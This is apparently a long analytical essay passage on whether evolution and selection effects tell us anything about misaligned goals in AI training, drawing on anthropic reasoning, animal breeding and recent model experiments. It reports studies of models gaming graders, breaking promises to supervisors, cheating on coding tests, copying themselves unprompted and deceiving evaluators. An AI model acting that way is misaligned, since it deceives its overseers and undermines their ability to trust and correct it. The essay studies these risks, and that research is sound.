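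Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts the arithmetic but argues that the conclusion ignores part of the evidence, because our survival is itself evidence that such eruptions are rare. Suppose that there was one eruption in the last 11 million years, and that the chance per million years is either 1/2 or 1/11. Our ancestors would have had about a 0.14% chance of lasting that long at the higher rate and a 39% chance at the lower one, so their survival favours the lower rate by about 281 to one. Among histories with survivors, a single eruption is 3.9 times as probable at the higher rate, which is the effect that Ćirković and colleagues describe. The two together favour the lower rate by 72 to one. A coin that landed heads once in 11 tosses would give exactly the same ratio, with no deaths or observers involved.

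Thomas defends this with a story about Jack, who lives on Earth, and Jill, who lives on Mars, where no eruption can kill anyone. Jill can study Earth's history and would have seen any eruption that ended life there. She should estimate the rate of eruptions from their observed frequency, just as she would estimate a coin's chance of landing heads from past tosses. Jack can know everything that Jill knows about both planets. The only important difference between them is who they are, which has no bearing on volcanoes, so he should reach the same estimate.

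Thomas also returns to the net that catches only big fish. If the size of the holes has nothing to do with the pond, the catch is no evidence about small fish. But if someone designed the net to catch every fish in this pond, the big holes are themselves evidence that it has no small ones. Thomas thinks the fact that life has lasted until now is evidence in the same way.

However, Thomas's example has someone alive in every generation, whereas Earth had no observers for most of its history. If the example's early generations belong to the reference class, SSA also treats living late as evidence of low risk, because you could have lived early. But if the class includes only evolved intelligent beings, and there are many planets, all of its members will find that their planet escaped disaster long enough for them to evolve, however dangerous such planets are. The anthropic shadow then returns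 under SSA. The comparison with Jill also seems to make our evolution evidence that intelligence evolves easily, since Jill could have seen Earth remain without intelligent life. Anyone who agrees with Bostrom that our existence is no evidence of this has a reason to resist the comparison.

Thomas's reasoning undermines Cannell's argument from ruins. If Jill looked at Earth today, the chance that she would see neither ruins nor an earlier survivor is e^(−m), whatever share of technological species die out. Cannell takes it as given that no earlier survivor occupied the planet, but that is evidence too. It favours the hypothesis that technological species usually die out exactly as much as the missing ruins favour the hypothesis that they usually survive.

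But the same reasoning supports Cannell's other evidence, that humans are still here. Suppose that either 90% or 10% of species die out when they first become intelligent enough to build cities. The probability that Jill would see humans survive this stage is 10% on the first hypothesis and 90% on the second, so their survival favours the second by nine to one. SIA gives the same ratio if both hypotheses imply that equally many species reach this stage. Under SSA, if the reference class contains only later species that have reached our stage, our survival is not evidence for either hypothesis, though the missing ruins may still be some evidence. No single approach lets Cannell use both pieces of evidence at full strength.

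Even if the nine-to-one ratio is correct, it covers only dangers that humans have already passed. Industrial civilisation is about 300 years old. A species whose goals would lead it to stop reproducing once it could upload its minds to computers would look as successful at this stage as ours does.

### Simulated ancestors

Cannell adds in a footnote that selection effects also favour success through the simulation argument. Bostrom, who published this argument in 2003, supposed that an advanced civilisation could simulate its ancestors in enough detail that the simulated people would be conscious and believe their world was real. If 1% of civilisations like ours each went on to run a thousand such simulations, there would be ten simulated histories for every original one, and about 91% of people with lives like ours would live in a simulation. Bostrom concluded that at least one of three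 claims is true: almost no civilisations like ours reach that level of technology, almost none of those that reach it run many simulations of their ancestors, or we are almost certainly in a simulation.

Cannell reasons that civilisations that succeed in aligning AI will probably run many simulations of their past, and those that fail won't. Suppose that 90 in 100 civilisations succeed on one hypothesis and 10 in 100 on another, and that each success leads to a thousand simulations with as many people as the original history. Counting originals and simulations, every 100 civilisations then produce 90,100 histories like ours on the first hypothesis and 10,100 on the second. Under SIA, our existence favours the first hypothesis by almost nine to one. Under SSA, it favours neither if the reference class is everyone who lives at a stage like ours. If the class also includes the enormous populations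 that successful civilisations might have later, our position favours the second hypothesis, because living this early would be surprising if success were common.

The result also depends on a guess about what misaligned AI would do. An AI that had taken over from its makers might simulate its own planet's history to learn how other civilisations behave. If each failure led to ten thousand simulations and each success to a thousand, the same calculation would favour failure by nearly five to one. A civilisation that shared our values might refuse to run any, since an accurate simulation of the past would make conscious people live through its plagues and wars. Nobody knows whether simulated people would be conscious, and if they wouldn't be, they shouldn't be counted as observers.

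Cannell also uses simulations to defend the claim that evolution succeeded, arguing that if people give up their bodies but simulate their ancestors, the information in human DNA will still exist in more copies than ever. A commenter replied that with a loose enough definition of DNA, almost any future would count as a success for evolution.

The simulation argument weakens the rest of Cannell's case. If we live in a simulation, the fossils and the small populations of other apes are part of the program, which may have started long after the events they seem to record. The more confident we are that we are simulated, the less we can learn about natural selection from our apparent history.

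## Is AI training enough like evolution for the lessons to carry over?

Correcting for selection effects tells us how much human history shows about evolution, but a fact about evolution is evidence about AI training only if the two processes share whatever caused it. If people ignore their genetic fitness because of something peculiar to natural selection, that gives us no reason to expect an AI to ignore its training objective.

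### What dies with the animal

Pope (2023) argues in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that the sudden growth in human abilities and our indifference to fitness both had causes that AI training lacks. The "sharp left turn" is Soares's prediction that an AI's abilities will suddenly jump and its alignment will fail to keep up.

The argument starts from the fact that an animal learns throughout its life, but nearly everything it has learned disappears when it dies. Natural selection then slightly changes which genes are common in the next generation. So there are two learning processes, one inside the other. The genes determine how a brain learns and what it finds rewarding, but the animal's habits and knowledge come from learning during its lifetime.

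Learning within a lifetime is much faster than genetic evolution. Pope assumes, conservatively, that a brain makes two updates a second, or about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while the genome gets one. For most of history this made little difference because each new brain had to start learning from scratch. Then humans began to pass on some of their learning through culture. Even if only one part in ten thousand survived each generation, culture would accumulate information about 100,000 times faster than genes. On this account, our ancestors' brains had been improving smoothly, and human abilities increased suddenly because learning could now accumulate across generations.

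AI developers never had that bottleneck. Training adjusts the same network that later does the work, and the network keeps what it has learned. Developers train new models from scratch, but each one uses far more computing power than the last, so reusing the earlier effort would speed up progress much less than culture did. Pope says that to repeat evolution's leap, developers would have to create an inner learning process whose objective left out human values, give it about a billion times as much optimisation as the outer process, and let it run unsupervised. Even developers who cared only about performance would have no reason to do this. One well-known experiment with nested learning used 10 to 40 times as much computation on the inner process as on the outer one, and later researchers got about the same results with almost no inner process.

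Pope makes a similar argument about goals. The argument from failure relies on humans behaving differently in a new environment than in the one where they evolved, but no individual went through that change. A forager and an office worker each learned their goals from their own surroundings, so they are more like two separate training runs than like one AI before and after deployment. The brain's reward circuitry also makes no reference to genetic fitness, so it is hardly surprising that people don't learn to value fitness. Pope concludes that the human mismatch is no evidence that AI systems will have extreme mismatches too.

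This explains the leap in abilities better than it explains the mismatch in goals. Evolution could influence what people want only through their genes, whereas training adjusts the network directly, which removes one source of mismatch. But training still can't write a goal into the network. It scores only what the network does, so the same ambiguity arises as with the maze agent.

### Was culture a one-off?

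Pope still thinks AI could progress very quickly, either because AI systems contribute to AI research or because they seek out new data to train on. The AI commentator Mowshowitz, in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, replies that both closely resemble culture, since people also work out how to train other people and prepare special lessons for their children. Pope accepts some resemblance but expects a smaller jump, because neither process would suddenly release an optimiser many orders of magnitude faster than anything before it. Mowshowitz thinks that many copies of an AI as good at research as a person, all working at machine speed, could do that. AI systems already do some AI research, so the disagreement is now about how large the effect will be.

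Mowshowitz also considers Pope's three conditions too strict, because an inner process can escape control without a billion times as much optimisation as the outer process, if it is better at whatever matters. Supervision may not help if the supervisor is too weak. Births and deaths, for example, still affect which human cultures survive, but they haven't kept those cultures devoted to reproduction.

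Pope's conclusion depends on our knowing why human abilities leapt ahead, and critics doubt that we do. Animals had ways to pass on more than their genes long before humans evolved. Young animals imitate their parents, and beavers leave dams to their offspring. In some areas of a monkey's cortex, about a tenth of the neurons fire both when the monkey performs an action and when it watches another monkey do the same, which may help it imitate others. If passing on learning was so valuable, it is odd that other animals made so little use of these abilities.

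The decisive event may have been when ideas appeared that could spread and improve, which made culture a second evolutionary search. If reciting a particular 128-bit string had given our ancestors a magic power, they could have had more than enough capacity to teach the string to their children for a million years before anyone found it by chance. If human culture also began long after our ancestors had the capacity for it, something similar could happen in AI with little warning.

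Pope's defenders can answer that imitation is much weaker than speech. Copying a movement doesn't tell you why it works, and inheriting a dam doesn't teach a beaver to build a better one. This makes Pope's history plausible, but plausibility isn't enough for the argument, which says we should ignore evolution altogether *if* we understand the mechanism and know that it doesn't apply to AI.

Pope illustrates that conclusion by imagining a firm whose cars sometimes explode because it uses landmines as hubcaps. Other carmakers can learn almost nothing from it. Mowshowitz replies by imagining a history in which civilisation developed gradually over millions of years and people consciously tried to maximise their genetic fitness. He argues that we should find such a history reassuring, so the history we actually observe should worry us at least a little. This is correct unless we are certain that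 none of the relevant causes carry over to AI, but it doesn't establish how much we should worry.

### The designer who went away

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, agrees with Pope that evolution is a poor model of AI training but still expects something like the sharp left turn. In his January 2025 review, *Sharp Left Turn Discourse*, Byrnes compares the genome to the code that developers write, and what a person learns during life to what an AI learns in training. His analogy replaces natural selection with an imaginary demigod called Ev.

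In a thought experiment, a designer named Ev creates humans 100,000 years ago and wants them to have high genetic fitness. She gives them a powerful learning algorithm, makes injuries hurt and sugar taste good, and checks that they do well in Africa. Then she leaves them alone until 2025. When she returns, people are taking drugs to suppress the appetite she gave them and satisfying their urge to explore by playing video games indoors. Ev knew every detail of the drives and the learning algorithm, but she could hardly have predicted this.

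Byrnes thinks the cause is an ongoing process in which people come up with ideas, pick out the good ones and build on them indefinitely, rather than a single switch from genes to culture. Each round creates new options, and old drives respond to them in new ways. If Ev came back after another 100,000 years, she would probably be even more shocked. An AI that learned in this open-ended way would also keep changing its own circumstances, and its developers might be just as surprised by what it came to want.

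In early 2025, Byrnes thought that publicly available models hardly learned like this, because what they worked out in one conversation didn't become part of what they knew. AI systems have since produced proofs that show they can come up with new ideas and recognise good ones. It is less clear how far they can build on their own discoveries without people deciding what to keep.

Developers can also test a system before release, examine its internal workings and correct it as it runs, none of which Ev did. Byrnes agrees that supervision matters a great deal, since Ev did nothing for 100,000 years, but doubts that people will be able to follow everything an AI does once its learning is open-ended. A commenter adds that developers specify what they want in much more detail than Ev did. Language models are trained on court rulings, philosophy and millions of accounts of how people felt about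 what happened to them, whereas Ev relied on a few crude drives for things like food and comfort.

Replacing evolution with Ev makes the comparison with training closer, but it doesn't remove the selection effect, since anyone advanced enough to tell this story would have surprised their own Ev. That leaves Byrnes's explanation of why Ev was surprised, which has to be justified without using the human example as evidence.

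### Long chains of thought

Pope wrote in April 2023, before developers began training language models to reason at length. Developers now have models write long chains of thought on hard problems and reinforce the chains that lead to correct answers. This is a form of reinforcement learning, in which training makes a system more likely to repeat actions that earned a reward. It is closer to natural selection than learning to predict human text is, because the reward can depend on the outcome without anyone supplying the right steps. Some of Pope's readers have asked whether long chains of thought come close to meeting the three conditions, since so much happens within each chain before training adjusts the network.

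The resemblance is limited. A chain of 100,000 steps is about 12,000 times shorter than Pope's figure of 1.2 billion updates per human generation. Training can also reward or penalise particular steps in a chain, whereas an animal's experiences don't rewrite the genes it passes on. And the network isn't wiped after each chain, so it keeps whatever it has learned about human values from human writing.

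*On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) finds that the top 1% of the update reinforcement learning makes to a network is enough to recover the gains in reasoning. This suggests that reinforcement learning mostly draws out and redirects abilities the model has already learned from human writing, a starting point evolution didn't have. But the result concerns reasoning, and a small change to a network could still make a large difference to its goals. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* looks at how a model's starting point affects its later training. In a "rich-get-richer" process, a behaviour that is already common gets more chances to earn rewards, and so becomes more common still. A model might therefore keep the habits it starts with, whether good or bad.

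Other recent work finds a closer connection with evolution. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies the Price equation, which biologists use to track how selection changes the average level of a trait. If offspring otherwise resemble their parents, the change in one generation is

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄,

where z is the trait, w is fitness and bars mark averages. The trait spreads if it tends to go along with high fitness, whether or not it contributes anything. In a simple simulation of reinforcement learning, reward depended on a hidden measure of how good each action was. A trait that tended to accompany good actions became more common, one that tended to accompany bad actions became rarer, and the equation tracked both closely. The argument from failure depends on something similar, that selection favours whatever goes along with success and not only the thing we would call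 its objective. Reinforcement learning seems to share this cause.

A shared equation doesn't always mean much. *Direct From Darwin* (2026) describes a law, due to Frank, that covers both natural selection and the gradient descent used to train networks:

Δθ = Mf + b + ξ.

Here Δθ is the change in whatever is being adjusted, f is the force pushing it, M determines how strongly it responds in each direction, b is a bias and ξ is random noise. The law also covers Bayesian updating, the standard way to revise probabilities from evidence, so it is too general to show that two processes will produce similar goals. *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) points out a difference that the equation allows. Gradient descent can be seen as selecting among the many random patterns in an untrained network, but unlike evolution, which has mutation, it has no built-in way to add new variation to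 what it has selected.

Reinforcement learning might also fail in a way that evolution didn't. In the toy model in *Physics of RL*, training on more diverse tasks makes a system more likely to reason about how to get reward, instead of just behaving in ways that happen to earn it. Such a system would match its outer objective better than humans match theirs, but it could still be badly misaligned if its developers wanted honest work and the reward only measured whether the work looked good. We can't learn about this failure from human history, because humans ended up poorly matched to their outer objective.

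### Dogs and their breeders

In 2023, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that natural selection will tend to make AI systems selfish. He relied on the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals vary, some variants reproduce more than others, and offspring resemble their parents. In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich answer him by distinguishing natural selection, which has no intended result, from breeding, where the breeder has one.

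AI development may well meet these conditions, but so does dog breeding, which has produced many meek and obedient animals. Boudry and Friederich think it matters more who controls reproduction. In the wild, selfish animals usually leave more offspring, but breeders often kill dogs that attack people or keep them from breeding. People still decide which AI systems to copy, change or abandon, so domestication is the better comparison.

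Domestication doesn't guarantee safety. Some breeders wanted vicious dogs, and an army might select AI systems for how well they kill. Breeders can also get traits they never wanted, as when a dormant gene became active again and made potato plants poisonous. For most of history they knew nothing about the molecular basis of heredity, and AI developers understand their networks about as poorly. An AI that knew how developers chose between systems might also hide its motives, though Boudry and Friederich point out that it would already need to have selfish motives.

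Breeding is useful evidence partly because it mostly avoids the selection effect. A scientific civilisation may need farming, so we might have been bound to find some success in breeding crops. But we would surely still be here if dogs had proved impossible to tame. Breeding is also closer to alignment than natural selection is, because breeders want a particular result. The main weakness of the comparison is that dogs can't reason about what their breeders are trying to do.

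In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), Boudry discusses a paper by the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels, who distinguish "breeder" scenarios from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection acts without human control. Boudry thinks we are further from an ecosystem scenario than they suggest. Their *Reply to Boudry* (2026) answers that AI systems have already copied themselves without being explicitly told to, and that even controlled breeding can go wrong. As AI systems grow more complex, developers will have to judge them by their behaviour, and tests of behaviour can miss rare catastrophic failures. For example, if an AI would do something disastrous in one task out of a million, 10,000 random tests would have a 99% chance of missing it.

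Developers might also let AI systems design their own successors. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models this case, with deliberate choices replacing random mutations. If deceiving human evaluators helps a system spread more than its capability alone would, selection favours both capability and deception. Boudry and Friederich are right that this wouldn't be blind evolution, but developers would no longer choose the target of selection.

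### How doubt shrinks nine to one

It is still unclear whether AI training shares the causes of the human mismatch. An original calculation, again with arbitrary figures, shows how that doubt weakens the evidence. On the earlier figures, finding that humans don't pursue fitness favoured the hypothesis that mismatches are common over the hypothesis that they are rare by nine to one (0.9 against 0.1). But those hypotheses were about evolved species, whereas we want to know how common mismatches are in AI training.

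Suppose there is a 0.2 probability that evolution shares the relevant causes with training and so produces mismatches equally often. Otherwise, we had a 0.5 chance of finding a mismatch in ourselves whatever is true of AI. The probability of finding one is (0.2 × 0.9) + (0.8 × 0.5) = 0.58 if training usually produces mismatches, and (0.2 × 0.1) + (0.8 × 0.5) = 0.42 if it rarely does. The likelihood ratio falls from nine to about 1.4, so finding a mismatch would raise a 50% credence that mismatches are common in AI to only 58%.

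The table compares this discount with the correction for selection. The last column assumes that SSA holds and that species with a mismatch are ten times as likely as others to develop science.

| Probability that evolution shares the relevant causes | Likelihood ratio without a filter | Likelihood ratio with a tenfold filter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 1.9 |
| 0.5 | 2.3 | 1.4 |
| 0.2 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
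| 0.05 | 1.1 | 1.03 |

Observation selection alone would reduce the ratio to 1.4 only if a mismatch made a species about 23 times as likely to develop science. That seems too high, since fitness-seekers would also have uses for science. Observation selection also matters mainly under SSA, whereas the discount for doubtful similarity applies under either rule. So the discount is probably the larger correction, unless you are fairly confident that evolution and training are alike.

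Optimists have to make this adjustment too. If the probability of shared causes is 0.2, the nine-to-one ratio that Cannell might get from human survival also falls to 1.4. The 90-to-one ratio from human concern for strangers falls to about 1.5, if we use it to estimate how often training produces such concern. Learning more about evolution would barely raise these ratios. If the human result had been certain on one hypothesis and impossible on the other, the ratio would still be only 0.6 to 0.4, or 1.5. Raising the probability of shared causes to 0.8 would increase the ratio from the original nine-to-one evidence to 4.6.

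The right figure for that probability depends on which lesson you want to carry over. For the claim that learned goals can differ from the outer objective, 0.2 may be too low, because both evolution and reinforcement learning favour traits that merely accompany success. It may be too high for the claim that an AI's abilities will improve as suddenly as ours did, since our sudden improvement may have depended on a bottleneck that AI developers never had.

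## What evidence about how goals form is free of this bias?

Some evidence about how goals form doesn't depend on how our species arose, including evidence from how children acquire values, how breeders change animals' temperament, and how companies train AI systems. People would be here to study these processes whether they went well or badly, so they can see the failures as well as the successes. Evidence from AI training also needs little discounting for dissimilarity, at least when the question is about systems like today's.

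### The reward button

Pope has argued separately that to understand how outer objectives turn into learned goals, we should look at how individual people come to value things. Evolution shaped the brain's learning process and reward circuitry, but given a particular person's brain and surroundings, it has no further influence on what that person comes to value. Researchers can also observe and experiment on people as they learn, whereas they have to guess at much of our ancestors' environment. And the species evolved only once, while billions of people have each learned their values with a slightly different brain in slightly different surroundings.

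Pope suggested giving roughly 60% of the weight to evidence from human learning, 4% to evolution and 36% to other sources, from economics to experiments on neural networks. Pope later moved a good deal of weight to the results on neural networks.

Pope also thinks evolution could not have made us value genetic fitness as such. Selection needs differences between individuals, and since none of our ancestors had the concept of genetic fitness, none could value it more than others did. An AI trained on human writing learns concepts such as honesty, so it doesn't face that obstacle.

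In one person's learning, the outer objective is the brain's reward signal, and people's goals don't match it. Most people wouldn't press a button that would flood their brain with reward but kill someone they love, although nothing else they could do would bring as much reward. Still, as the earlier example of dogs suggests, what people value is clearly related to what they have found rewarding. Some changes to the rewards seem to make little difference to what people value. Blind people presumably don't get whatever rewards the brain attaches to the sight of other people, but there is no obvious sign that they care about others any less.

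Pope expects values like the love of dogs to survive a large increase in a person's power, though this may depend on the person. This claim is hard to check, and the history of people with absolute power gives some reason to doubt it.

### Eight billion people or two?

The number of people is less impressive than it looks, because they are so alike. If every pair among n cases has a correlation of ρ, their average is only as informative as the average of

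n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent cases. Individual quirks cancel out as you add more cases, but whatever the cases have in common stays in the average however many you add.

Suppose we want to know how learning turns rewards into values across all the intelligent species that could evolve. Assume, arbitrarily, that half of the variation among their members is between species, so that all humans share that half through their common genome. Then the correlation between humans, ρ, is 0.5, and eight billion people count as about two independent cases. The first ten people count as 1.8, so the rest add only about 0.2. If humans shared a tenth of the variation, they would count as ten cases, and if they shared nine-tenths, as 1.1.

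This bias affects questions about what all humans have in common, such as whether learners usually come to care about their companions. Humans are a much better sample for questions about differences between people. Having nearly the same genome helps in studying how upbringing affects values, for example, because you can compare different upbringings while the rest stays roughly constant.

The English and Romanian Adoptees study followed 165 children whom British families adopted from Romania after its communist government fell in 1989. Most had spent their early lives in institutions with very little care. Those who spent less than six months in an institution grew up much like 52 children adopted within Britain. Those who stayed longer were more likely to have lasting problems, including being unusually willing to go off with strangers. A child's time in an institution depended largely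 on how old the child was when the government fell, so the comparison is closer to an experiment than most adoption studies are.

Some observation selection remains in the evidence about how learning works in all humans. A species whose young hardly ever learned to live together would not produce psychologists, so we may have been bound to find that human learning usually produces workable social values. But our existence didn't depend on how any of the Romanian children turned out. More generally, researchers can study people who feel little for others as easily as people who feel a great deal, and compare what they experienced.

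### Belyaev's foxes

Breeders choose the target of selection, whereas nobody chose it when humans evolved, and people choose at most part of it when a child grows up. In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitri Belyaev began to breed silver foxes for tameness. Lyudmila Trut, who ran the experiment with Belyaev and continued it after his death, described its first forty years in a 1999 article. The experiment started with 30 males and 100 females from a fur farm in Estonia. Each month an experimenter offered every pup food while trying to stroke it. When the foxes were about seven months old, the researchers graded them. Foxes in the lowest grade fled or bit, those in the next let people pet them, and those in the highest wagged their tails. The researchers later added an "elite" grade for foxes that whimpered for attention and licked people's hands like dogs.

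The researchers let only about 5% of the males and 20% of the females breed. They didn't train the foxes and kept human contact short, so that any tameness would come from genes rather than habit. In the tenth generation, 18% of pups were elite, and in the twentieth, 35% were. After 30 to 35 generations and some 45,000 foxes, the figure was between 70% and 80%. From about 1970, the institute also bred a line for aggression, and those foxes became more hostile to people.

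As with dogs, our existence didn't depend on the result of Belyaev's experiment. Belyaev also chose the goal beforehand, so Collman's objection to the argument from approval, that people choose the goal after seeing the result, doesn't apply.

Critics usually object that the founding foxes were not wild. In 2020, Lord, Larson and colleagues traced them to fur farms in eastern Canada, where people had bred foxes since the late nineteenth century and had already selected some for docility. They mainly disputed the popular claim that selection for tameness alone produced floppy ears and patchy coats, since farm foxes already had some of these traits. Belyaev's head start makes the speed of the change less impressive. It does less to weaken the conclusion that selection can change an animal's temperament in a chosen direction, because the aggressive line came from similar stock. The same institute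 has also bred tame and aggressive lines of rats from wild-caught founders since 1972. The head start may even suit a comparison with AI, since developers begin reinforcement learning with a network that has already learned a lot from human writing.

Breeding has clear limits too. Boudry and Friederich note that after thousands of years of domestication, dogs still sometimes bite, and cattle and pigs still struggle when people try to slaughter them. No real breeder has come close to producing an animal like the cow in a Douglas Adams novel that was bred to want to be eaten. But farmers have had little reason to try, because they can restrain or stun an animal that wants to live, so pigs' struggling is weak evidence that nobody could breed it out.

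The foxes also changed in ways nobody had selected for. Brian Hare and colleagues reported in 2005 that fox kits from the tame line were as good as puppies at using a person's pointing finger to find food. This surprise was welcome, but unselected changes need not be. Like dogs, the foxes couldn't work out what their breeders wanted, whereas a fox that understood the breeding programme could have licked the experimenter's hand without liking people.

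### Running past the coin

Researchers can also examine goals in AI systems. In 2022 Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they put the coin somewhere else, the agent often ignored it and ran to the end. The experiment let researchers measure what the maze with the red doors had shown only as a thought experiment, but the agent was simple and unaware that it was in training.

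Larger systems also acquire traits that nobody rewarded directly, much as the foxes did. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* tested the Price equation on language models, and its estimates closely tracked how common various traits became during reinforcement learning.

Some researchers worry most about models becoming interested in the reward itself. During reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores a model's answers. A model that tries to do what its developers intend and a model that tries to get a high score behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behavior, so ordinary tests can't distinguish them.

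In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether models follow the grader by changing what the models had learned about its preferences. They generated thousands of fake memos, news stories and papers about a world in which the grader prefers one thing and the developers or users prefer the opposite. They trained one copy of a model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped, then gave both copies the same tasks. The more the copies' behaviour differs in the grader's favour, the more the model is following the grader. They did not simply state a preference in the prompt, because a capable model may recognise that as a test.

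The experiment used four snapshots of OpenAI's o3, taken at different stages of one reinforcement learning run without safety training. Most of the conflicts were over harmless coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the later snapshots sided with the grader more strongly, though the increase was large on some tasks and small or uncertain on others. The snapshots' choices changed much less in conflicts that didn't involve the grader, such as those between users and company leadership.

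The same researchers then replaced coding style with honesty. A model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but needed the tool to finish its task. The table shows how often each snapshot broke its promise.

| Snapshot | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Each figure comes from about 300 attempts. A second test, which pressured the model to falsify regulatory reports, gave a similar pattern. The late snapshot could look either very honest or very dishonest, depending on what it had learned about the grader.

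Højmark and colleagues checked the method on three models that they had each trained to please a known party, and it mostly identified the right party. But on three of four sets of tasks, the model they had trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. They think this model had learned its role less well than the other two. They also looked for other explanations of the trend in o3, such as later snapshots absorbing the documents better, and found none that accounted for it.

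These results don't fit the pattern in human development very well. Most people would refuse to press the reward button, while o3 became more responsive to information about what earns reward. One difference is that a language model can learn from its training data that graders exist and what they look for, whereas our ancestors couldn't learn anything comparable about natural selection. In the toy model in *Physics of RL*, reasoning about reward can come to dominate even if it is very rare at first, if training is diverse enough. The rarer this reasoning is at first, the more diverse the training must be.

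Researchers are now trying to measure such pressures rather than argue about them by analogy. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal account of which pressures in training make a trait more or less common. The framework is meant to identify what makes misaligned traits spread so that developers can treat the cause. The paper reports tests of it on several models and training setups. If it continues to work, developers will need the human case less, since they could estimate the pressures on a particular goal from the training run in question.

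### Learning honesty from medical questions

Intended values can also spread well beyond the training examples. In an experiment at OpenAI, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues replaced 5% of a model's reinforcement learning data with realistic conversations that called for good judgement (*Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*). They rewarded fifteen traits, such as truthfulness, fairness, caution about irreversible harm and openness to correction. A second model got the same amount of training on ordinary data only.

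The model with the special data did better on 44 of 53 separately built tests of safety and helpfulness, and its average improvement across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. It improved significantly on 30 tests and declined significantly on three. In a stricter version, where all the special data was about health, the model still did better on 17 of 19 tests, including tests of deception and of cheating on impossible coding problems. Its score for not cheating rose from 0.136 to 0.400, so it still cheated a lot.

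The team could also check what caused the improvement, which nobody can do with human evolution. They trained another model on the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness instead of the chosen traits. This model showed no significant gain on any of ten representative tests, while the model rewarded for the traits had improved significantly on seven. The improvement therefore depended on what the developers rewarded, not on the conversations alone.

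This is better evidence for optimism about AI than human kindness is, because the developers picked the values first, the values carried over to different kinds of task, and there was a control. In earlier experiments, training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, made it behave badly in general. Good behaviour seems to generalise broadly too.

The 53 tests are not independent, however. Across a range of OpenAI models, scores on different alignment tests had an average correlation of about 0.107. If the improvements were correlated to the same degree, which is only a guess, the formula for correlated cases would make the 53 tests equivalent to about eight independent ones. All of them also compare the same pair of models, so they can't show how much the result would vary if the developers repeated the training.

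Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, tried to replicate the main results with public models and their own data. They succeeded with GPT-OSS-20B, a smaller OpenAI model, but got much weaker results with other models. They suspect their data wasn't good enough for them, or that newer models have less room to improve. Either could be true, but for now the effect is less general than the original experiment suggests.

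How much repeated training runs vary probably depends on how tightly the reward constrains the outcome. In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) trained a small model 60 times, letting it choose its own reward after each answer without giving it any criteria. Every run started from the same model and used the same prompts in the same order, but half the runs worded the request for a reward differently. The 60 resulting models all differed somewhat. One took on the persona of a party loyalist, and another praised its own answers as worthy of top marks. Zhong describes this as mostly a toy project, and developers don't ordinarily let a model set its own reward. But it shows that researchers can rerun training and compare the results, as Collman wanted to do with evolution.

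Højmark's group raises a harder problem for the optimistic result, which is that a model would also improve on tests of honesty and care if it had merely learned that graders like honest and careful answers. Jagadeesh and colleagues have some evidence of deeper change. When they told models to act as a bad medical adviser, the ordinary model's average score on five health tests fell from 0.395 to 0.144, while the specially trained model's fell only from 0.455 to about 0.336. But a grader scored these answers too. Someone could give the specially trained model fake documents in which graders reward dishonesty and see whether it stays honest.

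### Which failures do we hear about?

Our existence didn't depend on how any of the AI results came out, so they are free of this bias. But ordinary selection still affects which results reach us, because a model that cheats or threatens someone usually makes a more interesting paper than one that does its job.

Another original calculation, using arbitrary figures, shows how much selective publication could matter. Suppose researchers publish 80% of experiments that find a striking failure and 10% of those that don't. If half of all experiments find one, 89% of the published ones will report a failure. If only a tenth do, 47% will. A published failure therefore favours the higher rate over the lower by about 1.9 to one, whereas a failure in an experiment picked at random would favour it by five to one.

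Companies studying their own methods have the opposite incentive, since they would like to report that those methods work. The OpenAI team deserves credit for reporting three significant declines, but outsiders can't see the experiments that nobody wrote up.

Rates within an experiment are less prone to selection bias than anecdotes. The denominator of the 87% figure for broken promises includes the attempts in which the late snapshot kept its promise. The same paper also quotes some startling passages of the models' reasoning, which it labels as cherry-picked. These passages show that a model can reason this way, but not how often it does.

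Release also filters the evidence, because developers test models before offering them to the public and fix or hold back those that do badly. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 trained models have a bad goal, and that testing stops 90% of those and none of the others. Then 20 of the 820 released models, or 2.4%, have a bad goal, compared with 20% of all the trained models. But if the bad goal is to please graders, the tests might stop none of them, and the share among released models would still be 20%. So testing can make training look more reliable than it is while missing the failures that are hardest to detect.

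For this reason, it is hard to learn about training by ranking released models. Jagadeesh and colleagues found that scores for beneficial traits rose from o3 to GPT-5 and again to GPT-5.5. Training may have improved, or OpenAI may have become stricter about what it releases. Højmark's group avoided this problem by using intermediate snapshots, which had not been through safety training, but their results are weaker evidence about the models people actually use.

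Evidence from domestication has a similar bias, because people think of dogs and cows, where the attempts succeeded. By Jared Diamond's count, humans domesticated only 14 of 148 species of large plant-eating or omnivorous land mammals. But species that weren't domesticated, such as zebras, are still around, so researchers can count the failures and correct for the bias. AI researchers could make their own failures visible by registering experiments in advance, publishing dull results and giving outsiders access to unreleased models.

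### Failures that leave no record

No such reform would help with a failure in which a misaligned AI killed everyone, because no one would be left to record it. Our record of AI failures can include lost files and false reports but not human extinction, so observation selection still affects it, in the form of the anthropic shadow.

So far this has hardly affected the evidence, because few if any past systems could have killed everyone. Suppose that a certain kind of failure has a 50% chance of happening in some period, and that humanity would survive it in 999 cases out of 1,000. By the earlier formula for eruptions, survivors would underestimate its frequency by only about 0.05%. For studies of broken promises and cheating on code, the correction is far too small to matter.

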